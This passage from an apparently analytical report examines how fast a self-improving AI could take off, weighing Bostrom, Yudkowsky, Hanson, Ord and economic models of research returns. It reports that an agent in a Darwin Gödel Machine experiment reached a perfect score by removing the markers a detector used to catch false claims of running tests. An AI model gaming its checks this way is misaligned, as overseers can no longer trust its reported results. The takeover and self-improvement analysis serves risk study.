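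New skills mostly come from new learning, which is limited by the need for evidence from the outside world. A machine could train a successor on everything people have written about persuasion. But to find out whether the successor is more persuasive, the machine would have to test it on people, or on simulated people whose realism it had checked. It also can't simply learn from data it generates itself, because successive models trained on the output of earlier ones can lose variety and get worse, a problem known as model collapse. Extra copies don't solve this, because if a machine has a false belief about chemistry, its copies have it too.

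### The minimum starting ability

Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that AI design is a narrow skill like chess. He thinks building a machine with any one of the six superpowers is probably "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI in general. He also considers a specialised engineering AI that invents technology but can't do much else, and notes that it might need broad abilities to understand what its users want, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials. An AI that designs AI would face much the same demands. It would have to choose a promising idea, design an experiment, decide whether the idea deserves a large share of the available computers, and work out why a result was disappointing.

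Some parts of designing AI require narrower skills. A program can try thousands of settings and keep the ones that score best without understanding any of them, provided somebody has already decided what to score. Even then, small improvements take many tests to detect. Suppose the old version solves 50% of tasks and the new one solves 52%. If we test each version on separate, randomly chosen tasks, we need about 5,000 tasks per version for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. With 100 tasks each, chance would usually shift the result by more than the real improvement. A machine that tried hundreds of changes on a small test and kept the highest scorers would therefore keep many that scored well by luck.

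Deciding what to score is harder. If a new version is better at programming but worse at following instructions, whether it is an improvement depends on what it is for. The paperclip machine has a clear final standard, the number of paperclips, but it can't wait fifty years to see which version leads to more of them. It has to choose substitute measures that it can check soon, and choosing them well requires a good understanding of the world.

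*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more basic objection that Bostrom sometimes uses "intelligence" to mean the whole range of human cognitive abilities and sometimes to mean a single quantity that can rise. If it means the whole range, a superintelligence is by definition good at designing AI, but there may be no single thing for it to increase. It might have to improve each of the abilities that make a good AI designer separately, and in the right balance. If it means a single quantity, exponential growth makes sense, but a machine could have a lot of it and still be useless at building AI. Hanson made a similar point in 2014, writing that intelligence consists of many good mental modules and so "there's no one place to improve it".

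A commenter on the essay replied that an AI could work on several variables at once, and that a few features of the human mind might account for most of our ability to reason. This is enough to show that self-improvement doesn't require a single variable that controls intelligence, but not that every skill would improve equally. A better learning algorithm might help with everything that has plentiful data and do little for skills where each new piece of data takes a month of laboratory work.

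Yudkowsky also thinks an AI needs some minimum ability before it can sustain its own improvement. He once compared a newly built AI to a baby that would "almost immediately flatline" if it had to improve itself, so its programmers have to push it along at first. He has since said that his confident prediction of runaway improvement applies to machines well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, and he is less sure about machines below that. He thinks a machine could start from a lower level if its parts were easier to separate and test than those of a human brain, but he does not claim to know the minimum.

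### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, shows how quickly a machine can improve when it has a perfect measure of success. Earlier versions of AlphaGo learned from records of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go. Its neural network estimated which moves in a position were promising and which player would win. A search procedure used these estimates to look ahead, and usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The program played against itself in this way, and training adjusted the network to match the moves the search had found and the results of the games. The better network improved the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

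Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, noted that AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go after three days of playing against itself, and that it ran on only four of Google's specialised AI chips. DeepMind reported that after those three days it won all 100 games against the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version.

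The loop did improve the program's play, but it didn't change the learning method, which DeepMind's researchers had written and which was the same on the third day as on the first. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed software of this general kind. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use his distinction between "weak" recursive self-improvement, in which a program gets better at its tasks within a fixed framework, and the "strong" form, in which it gets better at improving itself. AlphaGo Zero's self-improvement was fast but weak in this sense. According to Zhang and colleagues, weak self-improvement always runs into diminishing returns, and no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong form.

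AlphaGo Zero's skill was also limited to Go. DeepMind soon applied AlphaZero, a more general version of the method, to chess and the Japanese game shogi, but it had to train a separate network for each game. Unlike AI design, all three games have exact rules that a computer can simulate with little computation, and they have a clear winner.

Yudkowsky nevertheless thought AlphaGo Zero counted in his favour against Hanson. Hanson had argued that an AI would need a great deal of specialised knowledge, gathered by many firms, so no single project could race ahead. AlphaGo Zero used none of the knowledge of Go that humans had built up over centuries, and it played better without it. Its design was simpler than its predecessor's, and it came from a single laboratory. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than all of them.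 Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo isn't a general AI. But he wanted anyone who thought the real world was different, because its facts are hard to learn quickly, to state that assumption explicitly, since so much would depend on it.

Hanson replied that he had never denied that AI could make rapid progress in particular areas, but he doubted that one small system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had several simple, general tools that beat humans at particular jobs, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. In his experience, programmers solve most real problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, so one more tool is little evidence of whether a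 final tool will suddenly make everything else unnecessary. He agreed that neither view was easy to prove wrong, and said that broad artificial systems, once they existed, would provide better evidence.

Yudkowsky was right that accumulated human expertise can be a surprisingly weak barrier, but his example was a game-playing program that could generate unlimited practice games and know the true result of each. Hanson rightly objected that we can learn very little from that program about how skill in one area becomes skill in others, which is the step Bostrom's bootstrap needs.

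### Programs that improve algorithms and agents

More recent systems work on software, so their improvements can be used to improve AI. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the system keeps the promising ones as starting points for further changes.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method for such matrices. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about three quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth. Google also used it to improve job scheduling in its data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve is built on Gemini, and it helped to train Gemini by speeding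 up one important operation by 23%. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, or one day in a 100-day run.

People chose these problems and supplied the evaluators. AlphaEvolve doesn't need to understand why faster training is desirable, because faster training gets a higher score. It is therefore useful evidence that a system can help to improve AI without the full range of human judgement. However, the method only works on problems that a program can score.

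The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI released in 2025, is closer to a seed AI. It begins with a simple coding agent, which is a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent proposes and writes a change to its own code, and the system tests the new agent on programming problems. The system keeps an archive of agents, including some that aren't the current best, because a mediocre version sometimes leads to a very good one.

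After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a set of real software bugs had risen from 20% to 50%. On exercises in several programming languages, the system's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. It had found better ways to edit files, for example, and had begun producing several solutions and comparing them. These gains are large, but they came from making better use of the same language model, and better tools are of limited help when the model can't work out what is causing a bug.

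In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector used to find false claims, without fixing the underlying problem. A machine that rewrites itself thousands of times could accumulate many such changes if nobody with an independent view of the task checked them.

Later systems try to improve the way changes are chosen. An agent that scores well now may be a poor starting point for later improvements, so the Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how productive its descendants will be as a group, as Zhang and colleagues explain. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from 2026, develops the evaluators along with the agents, in separate stages so that the target doesn't shift constantly. This lets the system partly determine what counts as better. It also adds a new way to fail, since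 agents and evaluators could drift together towards something that isn't useful.

Models do worse when they have to rely entirely on their own judgement. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues review, models that criticise and rewrite their own answers stop improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, they often make correct reasoning incorrect.

### A threshold of self-reference

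Zhang and colleagues suggest a deeper reason for these limits. They start from von Neumann's work in the late 1940s on machines that build other machines. A factory machine usually makes things simpler than itself, but living things have produced more complicated descendants. Von Neumann thought there must be a critical level of complexity, below which each generation is simpler than the last and above which it can be equally or more complex. His self-reproducing machine carries a blueprint of itself. One part of the machine follows the blueprint to build a new machine, and another copies the blueprint so that the new machine has one too.

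Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for self-improvement. They replace reproduction with "introspection", by which they mean that a program simulates its own operation. No consciousness is involved. In their model, a function *f*<sub>T</sub> simulates a program for at most *T* steps, *V* scores what happened, and *M* changes the program in light of the score. Together they make a single operation,

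*f* = *M* ∘ *V* ∘ *f*<sub>T</sub>,

which takes in one program and produces a modified one. A result in the theory of computation, Kleene's second recursion theorem, says that for any operation of this sort that always finishes, there is some program ω that behaves exactly as *f*(ω) does. The time limit *T* is there to make sure that it finishes. Informally, a program can work with its own source code without anyone feeding the code in from outside. Zhang and colleagues use this to construct a program that simulates itself, scores the result and produces a changed successor, which can do the same.

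They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself in this way only if it starts with such a structure, and they don't think anyone has shown that current language models have it. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are far too numerous to fit into the text it can consider at once, and there is no established evidence that deployed models can inspect and control them. The Gödel Agent, another self-modifying system, rewrites the code that directs its language model but does not change the model itself.

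The mathematics shows that such a program exists, but not that it would keep getting better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. With an accurate simulation, a machine could predict how its successor will answer a question about chemistry, but the simulation would not show whether the answer is true.

I also doubt that the threshold would be much of a barrier in practice.

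Human researchers built today's language models without simulating their own brains or being able to interpret the weights of the models they trained. They tried things, measured the results and kept what worked. AI agents could do the same by training a successor from scratch and comparing it with the current model. The theorem about necessity covers finite, self-contained programs, so it does not apply to an AI laboratory with computers, data and experiments.

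Self-knowledge matters more for the paperclip machine because it faces Salib's problem of making sure that its successor keeps its goal. Test scores may not show whether it has.

### Broad models came first

In the scenario, the machine becomes good at AI design before it becomes good at everything else. Today's leading models developed in the opposite order. Developers trained them to predict enormous amounts of human writing, so they could discuss law, medicine and poetry before they were much use in AI research. They later became capable enough for AI companies to give them a substantial part of that research.

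This order partly supports each side of the old debate. Hanson expected broad ability to need a lot of complicated machinery, but language models got much of theirs from a fairly simple design and large amounts of data and computing power. Yudkowsky has said he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity it took. He also weakened the original scenario by concluding that if scaling alone can take a system to human level or somewhat beyond, the world might spend time with "interesting not-superintelligent" systems before any runaway self-improvement begins.

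One part of Bostrom's bootstrap is easier to believe if the AI already knows a good deal about people, physics and business, because it doesn't have to develop those abilities from programming skill alone. It still has to get from a good general level to one far above the best humans, and human writing helps less with that because it contains few examples of superhuman strategy or diplomacy to imitate. In programming and mathematics, a machine can practise against tests and proofs. If it wants to become a superhuman negotiator, it may have to wait months to learn whether a deal worked out, and even then it won't know what would have happened if it had asked for more.

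## What decides how fast intelligence grows

A machine might test a change to its code in seconds but wait months for the result of a negotiation, so the speed of a takeoff depends on how much of the work is slow and how much is fast. Bostrom's 2014 book reduces the question to one equation, in the chapter *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*:

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, and d*I*/d*t* is the rate at which it rises. *O* is optimization power, the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. *R* is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. Doubling *O* or halving *R* doubles the rate. Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative" until somebody finds a way to quantify its terms.

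Bostrom measures a takeoff from when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has modern tools and information to when it vastly exceeds the combined ability of all humanity. A fast takeoff lasts days at most, so people can do little except carry out existing plans. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, long enough to use existing institutions but not to build new ones. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so governments could negotiate treaties and train new experts. Bostrom concedes that nothing as large as a takeoff has ever happened at the fast or moderate speed. He still thinks a slow takeoff is improbable, because he expects recalcitrance to be low around human level and optimization power to rise.

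### Reasons to expect low recalcitrance

Bostrom argues that getting an AI beyond human level could be much easier than getting it to human level. Programmers might have everything they need except one key insight that takes them decades to find. When they find it, the AI could jump from below human level to far above it.

Bostrom also imagines a machine with two ways of solving problems, specialised techniques and general reasoning, which uses whichever gives the better answer. Suppose the techniques score 60 on a test, while the general reasoning scores 20 and gains 10 points a month. The machine's score will stay at 60 for four months, and its developers may conclude that it is very hard to improve. Then the score will climb by 10 points a month, though nobody is working any harder.

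Bostrom's other reasons involve unused reserves, which he calls "overhangs". One is text, since a machine that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed could master the Library of Congress within weeks. Another is hardware. If the first human-level AI ran on a single personal computer, a million dollars would buy enough machines to run thousands of copies. Bostrom thinks a reserve of ready-made algorithms is less likely, but he suggests that neural networks may have been one. Researchers set them aside because they took too much computing power, then returned to them when fast graphics chips made them practical to run.

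The example of the two problem-solving methods is the weakest of these. A participant in an online reading group on the book pointed out that the example explains how people might mistake low recalcitrance for high, but not why recalcitrance would be low. Brian Tomasik, who replied to Bostrom's chapter point by point in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), doubts that developers would make this mistake, since they would watch performance figures constantly. He also finds little precedent for the late insight. Neural networks arrived in stages over decades, and he thinks even the most important advances in machine learning may only have halved error rates.

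### Whether the reserves would still be there

Katja Grace, the researcher who led the reading group, used its guide to this chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, to object to the argument from reserves. An AI that could read very fast would probably have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read well. Similarly, if extra hardware is cheap and useful, developers will buy it long before their system reaches human level. The reserves are large only if the AI reaches human level without having used any of them.

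Tomasik makes the same argument step by step. Before a machine that reads like a ten-year-old, there would be one that reads like a six-year-old, and before that a cruder program working from text that people had simplified for it. Each would be more useful if it had read more, so its owners would have a commercial reason to give it all the text they could. This is roughly what happened with language models, so there is no longer a large body of unread text for the first human-level system to learn from.

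One participant in the reading group replied that the ability to use a reserve might appear all at once, but admitted that this suddenness would itself need explaining.

A better reply is about hardware, and it doesn't assume that any computers are idle. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a version of it in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*. AI companies need huge numbers of chips to serve their customers, so a company that develops a system able to do a researcher's job can load it onto chips that were running weaker models the day before. Aschenbrenner expects this to provide many millions of copies, perhaps equal to 100 million people, and expects them to run at ten or more times human speed soon afterwards. Developers can't get this gain earlier by running many copies of a weaker system, because even a million copies of a system that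 can't do research may not be able to do one researcher's work.

This answers Grace, but it supports Bostrom's argument less than he wanted. The extra copies provide one large increase in optimization power, and after that the company has to buy or build more chips. If systems master the parts of a researcher's job one at a time, even this increase will be spread over the time they take to master them all. Bostrom also concedes that the first human-level system may need expensive supercomputers, which would make it much harder to run a thousand times as many copies. This is one of his reasons for not ruling out a slow takeoff.

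### Rising effort and crossover

Bostrom divides optimization power into three parts:

*O* = *O*<sub>system</sub> + *O*<sub>project</sub> + *O*<sub>world</sub>

The effort to improve the machine comes from the machine itself, the team building it, and everyone else whose work the team can use. At first the machine contributes very little. As it begins to look promising, investors put in more money and more researchers join. Eventually the machine may do more to improve itself than all the people combined, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. After that, any gain in the machine's intelligence also increases the effort going into the next gain.

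Tomasik expects funding to surge before AI reaches human level, because companies and armed forces would be unlikely to ignore an AI that was almost as capable as a person. He guesses that funding might rise tenfold or fiftyfold, but notes that new recruits would need years of experience before they could do leading work. To see how much difference funding makes, Grace chose renewable energy as a test case before checking the results. Government funding in rich countries rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis, but the measures of technical progress she found were surprisingly weakly related to it. This is only one example, and funding may affect a factory-based technology differently from software.

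The crossover is also much harder to reach than it sounds. Grace asks what would happen if Google made its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's employees spend about 0.5% of their working time on searches, the change saves them 0.05% of it, and they produce the next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is far too weak to matter. For it to be strong, Google's products would have to do nearly all the work of improving themselves.

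Tomasik doubts that the moment when an AI can improve itself is special. People already understand the source code of AI systems and can improve it, and it should be easier to improve something far less intelligent than oneself than to improve an equal. By this reasoning, AI should progress fastest before it reaches human level. But an AI no cleverer than its engineers could still do much more work than they do, by running faster and in many copies. Tomasik calls this perhaps the strongest argument for a rapid takeoff. If the AI thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, it might do the work of 10,000 engineers. He adds, however, that there would probably be more than 10,000 human AI developers by then, and that the gain might happen only once.

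### How the assumed resistance changes the answer

Even if the crossover happens, we can't calculate a duration from the equation without specifying *R*. The example below is this report's, not Bostrom's. Let *O* = 1 + *I*, where 1 is a constant human contribution and *I* is the machine's. The machine starts at the crossover, with *I* = 1, and time is measured in years. The rows differ only in how recalcitrance depends on intelligence.

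| Recalcitrance | *I* after 1 month | *I* after 6 months | Time to reach *I* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* = 1/*I* (falls as intelligence rises) | 1.19 | 4.7 | 8 months |
| *R* = 1 (constant) | 1.17 | 2.3 | 6.2 years |
| *R* = √*I* (rises slowly) | 1.17 | 2.0 | 60 years |
| *R* = *I* (rises in proportion) | 1.16 | 1.9 | 993 years |

All four machines start with the same intelligence, effort and resistance, and they grow at the same rate at first. After a month, an observer with a slightly inaccurate test couldn't tell them apart. Their later growth depends on the assumption about *R*. After three months, one machine is in a moderate takeoff, while another will still be in a slow takeoff after nine centuries.

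Bostrom works through two cases in a box in the chapter. In the first, recalcitrance is constant and the machine supplies all the effort, so its intelligence grows exponentially. In the second, outside effort alone doubles the machine's capacity every 18 months, which requires *R* to fall as 1/*I*. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold rise takes just under 18 months, and intelligence in the equation reaches infinity at 18 months. The first row of the table shows the same growth on a shorter timescale. In both versions, the rise from the crossover to infinity takes exactly as long as one doubling would take with outside effort alone.

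Bostrom presents these cases as illustrations and says that many other paths are possible. He chose falling recalcitrance because it roughly fits the history of computing, if effort stayed constant while performance doubled every 18 months. In an endnote he acknowledges that the semiconductor industry's spending and workforce grew over that period, though he thinks an 18-month doubling per unit of effort is plausible once software advances are included. If effort had doubled along with performance, the same history would imply constant recalcitrance, and the example in the table would take 6.2 years instead of eight months. The predicted speed of a takeoff therefore depends heavily on estimates of how much research each improvement takes.

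Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, considers the opposite case in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017). He shows that if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is eventually only linear, as in the last row of the table. He is wrong to say that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom writes that the easiest improvements often come first, and compares research to a jigsaw puzzle, which gets harder after the edges are done and easier again near the end. But both cases Bostrom works out in the box have constant or falling recalcitrance.

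Benthall also tries to show that recalcitrance must become very high by looking at prediction, which he considers essential to intelligence. A machine's calculations can't get better than perfectly accurate, and its software can't run faster than its hardware allows. It can't intelligently choose better starting assumptions before it has any evidence, and it can't get new evidence without interacting with the outside world. These limits are real, but we can infer little from them about whether a machine would reach them just above human level or a million times further on. Kaj Sotala examined the limits of prediction in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* and found that they don't constrain AI much in practice. He concluded that AI systems might plausibly become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks.

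The durations in the table also depend on the unit of time. If everything ran 1,000 times faster, the machine with constant recalcitrance would need about two days, and the one in the last row would need a year. Bostrom suggests that a machine improving its software at electronic speed might double in intelligence in "mere seconds". A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, so a one-week takeoff would need a doubling roughly every 17 hours. The equation does not show whether the loop can run that quickly.

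### Growth to infinity

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) worked out which assumptions make such equations reach infinity in a finite time, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Hardly anyone thinks a real machine would become infinitely intelligent, and Ord expects some limit to stop the process earlier. But such an equation may still describe a long stretch of the growth before that limit.

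Suppose a system's capability is *A*, and it grows at a rate *f*(*A*) that depends only on how capable it already is. It then takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*) to gain a small amount d*A*. Adding up these times gives the total needed to climb from the starting level *A*<sub>0</sub> to infinity:

*t*<sub>∞</sub> = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), from *A*<sub>0</sub> to ∞

If this total time is finite, there is a singularity. When *f*(*A*) = *A*, every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many doublings take forever. When *f*(*A*) = *A*², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the times add up to one unit of time if *A* starts at 1.

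Economists usually set *f*(*A*) to some power of *A*, and any growth of this kind that is faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that growth with *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A* is also much faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity, because the integral is infinite. A system that starts at 10 and grows this way reaches about 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10<sup>20</sup> after three. Ord suggests that this could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers at work and each becomes slightly more productive as the others share their results. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be falling, but only as 1/log *I*.

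Only a narrow range of equations produces these cases, but they become much more common when the model includes the time that each improvement takes.

### Generation time

The equations so far assume that every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next one. Real AI development happens in steps, since a new model can't help design its successor until it exists. Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long one round of this loop takes.

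Suppose each pass through the self-improvement loop takes six months and adds *A*² to the system's capability, where *A* is its current capability. A system that starts at 1 will reach 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and will pass three million after two and a half years. If the same growth were continuous, capability would reach infinity after six months, when the stepwise system has only reached 2. A loop with a fixed length can't produce a singularity, because any finite period contains a finite number of steps, each of finite size.

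Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the loops of self-improvement keep getting shorter, and quickly enough. If the loops take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, halving each time, infinitely many of them fit into a year. If they take six months, then a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity. Ord proves that a singularity occurs only if the loop times add up to a finite number and capability grows without bound. A system that gained the same small amount in every loop would still reach infinity if its loops shortened fast enough.

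Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a loop of this kind in 1985. If computers take two years to double in speed, and AIs running on those computers do all the work of improving them, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Speed would become infinite after four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time between generations could really get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but he expects that kind of improvement to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Better pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from data, takes months. Replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

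He thinks growth could instead go through several phases. Human researchers drive exponential growth at first, and growth accelerates as AI takes over more of the work and the loop gets shorter. When the loop can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as the system approaches some ceiling.

Ord's result doesn't rule out a hard takeoff, because a takeoff doesn't need to reach infinity. If each loop took a day and doubled the system's capability, its capability would rise about a thousandfold in ten days. Ord also notes that if AI merely made research ten times faster, without otherwise changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year, which could be dangerous enough.

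But the result does show what a hard takeoff would need if each generation requires a long training run. Suppose AI does all the other work instantly. With three-month runs there are four generations a year, and each has to be about 5.6 times as capable as the last for a thousandfold rise in a year. With three-week runs there are about 17 generations, and each has to improve by about 50%. Neither is close to a takeoff in a week, which would require seven one-day generations that each multiplied capability by 2.7, or one training run that produced nearly the whole jump.

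Bostrom's late insight could still produce a single jump, but this would not be recursive self-improvement, because the new system would not have helped to create itself. The machine could avoid full training runs by adjusting an existing model or rewriting the code around it, but it would then depend on the kinds of improvement that Ord expects to run out soonest.

A machine could also use its discoveries to make training faster. If a discovery halves the computing needed to train a model, the machine can train an equally large model in half the time or spend the same time training a more capable one. It can't get the full benefit of both, so there is some tradeoff between shortening the loop and making each step larger.

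Researchers who take an intelligence explosion seriously usually discuss timescales of months. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson treat the length of training runs as one of two major obstacles to an explosion. They think dramatically more advanced systems could still follow within months of full automation, on the same computers. Davidson and Houlden's later model, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives about a 40% chance of at least three years' progress in four months or less, and about a 10% chance of at least ten years' progress in that time. They say some inputs involve "a fair amount of guesswork". In Bostrom's terms, four months is a moderate takeoff.

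Outsiders could therefore learn more from the length of a company's loop than from a recent burst of progress. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential but would not necessarily lead to a singularity. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can establish whether a singularity is coming without strong assumptions about what happens later. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

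### What the equation measures

All of this assumes that intelligence can be measured on a numerical scale. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* asked how to compare computers of different power. A computer that calculates twice as many square roots as another in the same time might seem twice as intelligent. But if doubling its power only lets it forecast the weather a fixed number of days further ahead, it seems better to say that its intelligence has risen by a fixed amount. If computing power doubles at regular intervals, intelligence grows exponentially on the first scale and linearly on the second.

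The same problem occurs with real measurements. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. As Ord explains, Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on a player's odds of winning. A program that gains 100 Elo points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 each year, which is exponential growth. The same program's recalcitrance could therefore look constant on one scale and rising on the other.

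Singularities are less sensitive to this, because if a quantity reaches infinity at a certain time, so does its logarithm. But some measures can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. Suppose a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes at some job until it makes none. The average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, while its success rate only rises to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. It measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at that type of task, but it might still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas.

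Many recent models avoid the problem by measuring efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a company gets from the same computers. This is easier to count, but Ord notes that such models describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. A thousand copies of a competent engineer are extremely useful, but they aren't one mind a thousand times as intelligent. Bostrom's thousandfold rise is similarly limited, since he says only that it would give the machine superintelligent speed.

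Yudkowsky, whom Bostrom quotes at length, thinks people exaggerate the differences in intelligence between humans. They tend to put a "village idiot" and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale, but he considers the gap between the two tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a human, because all human brains have nearly the same design. An AI might therefore seem stupid for years as it passed the levels of a mouse and a chimpanzee, then cross the whole human range in about a month. Bostrom agrees that building a machine as clever as the village idiot will almost certainly be harder than improving it until it surpasses everyone.

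The argument is good evidence that the human range isn't a special range for machines, but it doesn't show that a machine would cross it quickly. Getting from one design to a very similar one can take years if nobody knows which small change to make. Language models also don't fit well on a single line, since they had broad knowledge well before they were skilled at AI research. Bostrom says in an endnote that he used one dimension only to keep the drawing simple, and that his point would still hold with more. With more dimensions, though, there is no single month in which a machine passes Einstein, because it can cross the human range in programming years before it does so in negotiation.

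Tomasik accepts that small changes to a brain can greatly change what it achieves. His main criticism is that the scale compares minds in isolation. An Einstein with a million village idiots working for him would get further than an Einstein alone, and people already use software much less intelligent than themselves to do things they could never do unaided. If human intelligence is 1 and an AI that can build a better AI is 2, he thinks the world will pass through 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 on the way. Bostrom fixes his human and civilisation baselines at their 2014 levels, so a machine could complete a takeoff by his definition when people with better tools were also far above those baselines.

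## Whether research returns and resources can sustain the growth

Bostrom's equation doesn't specify how hard each improvement is compared with the last. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that an intelligence explosion would need every gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines, a condition he called the proportionality thesis. Suppose a machine that gains 10% in intelligence can design a successor that is another 10% more intelligent. The gains will continue as long as the thesis holds, but they may dwindle if it fails.

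Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He observes that Alan Turing's fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". The philosopher Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Some of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers, so Chalmers can't treat intelligence and design ability as the same thing.

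Both criticisms are fair, but the paperclip story only requires the thesis to hold long enough for a machine to improve from human level to far above it.

### The economists' condition

Economists have turned Chalmers's condition into one that they can partly measure, by replacing intelligence with efficiency. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given computer, and let *C* be the computing power available for running AI researchers. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is

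*L* = *CA*

Software that is twice as efficient therefore provides twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research labour improves technology:

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast.
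- β is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, a team of fixed size sees its percentage growth rate fall by about 24% each time *A* doubles.

Ord explains how recent models of AI progress combine the two equations. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δ *C*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. With computing power fixed, this rate rises as *A* rises only if λ is greater than β. In other words, the extra AI researchers from each improvement have to speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

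Papers use the letter *r* for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1 + λ − β. Many others use it for the returns ratio, λ/β, which is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Both equal 1 at the threshold, but they generally differ elsewhere, as these two worked cases show.

| With λ = 0.6 and fixed computing power | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
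|---|---|---|
| Exponent, 1 + λ − β | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Returns ratio, λ/β | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Time each doubling takes, compared with the last | 13% less | 15% more |
| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year | 5.8 years | 20 years |

The threshold determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but we also need to know how fast it starts. Even when growth accelerates, a thousandfold improvement takes almost six years if the first doubling takes a year.

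### Estimates of the returns ratio

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier to measure. If research effort and software efficiency have both grown at steady rates, the returns ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. A field whose efficiency quadruples each time its research effort doubles has a ratio of 2.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his estimate with earlier ones. Eth and Davidson compared the growth in research inputs with how quickly efficiency doubled in several areas of software. Davidson and Houlden used data on computer vision, Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs, and Ho and Whitfill covered both vision and language models.

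| Estimate | Data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

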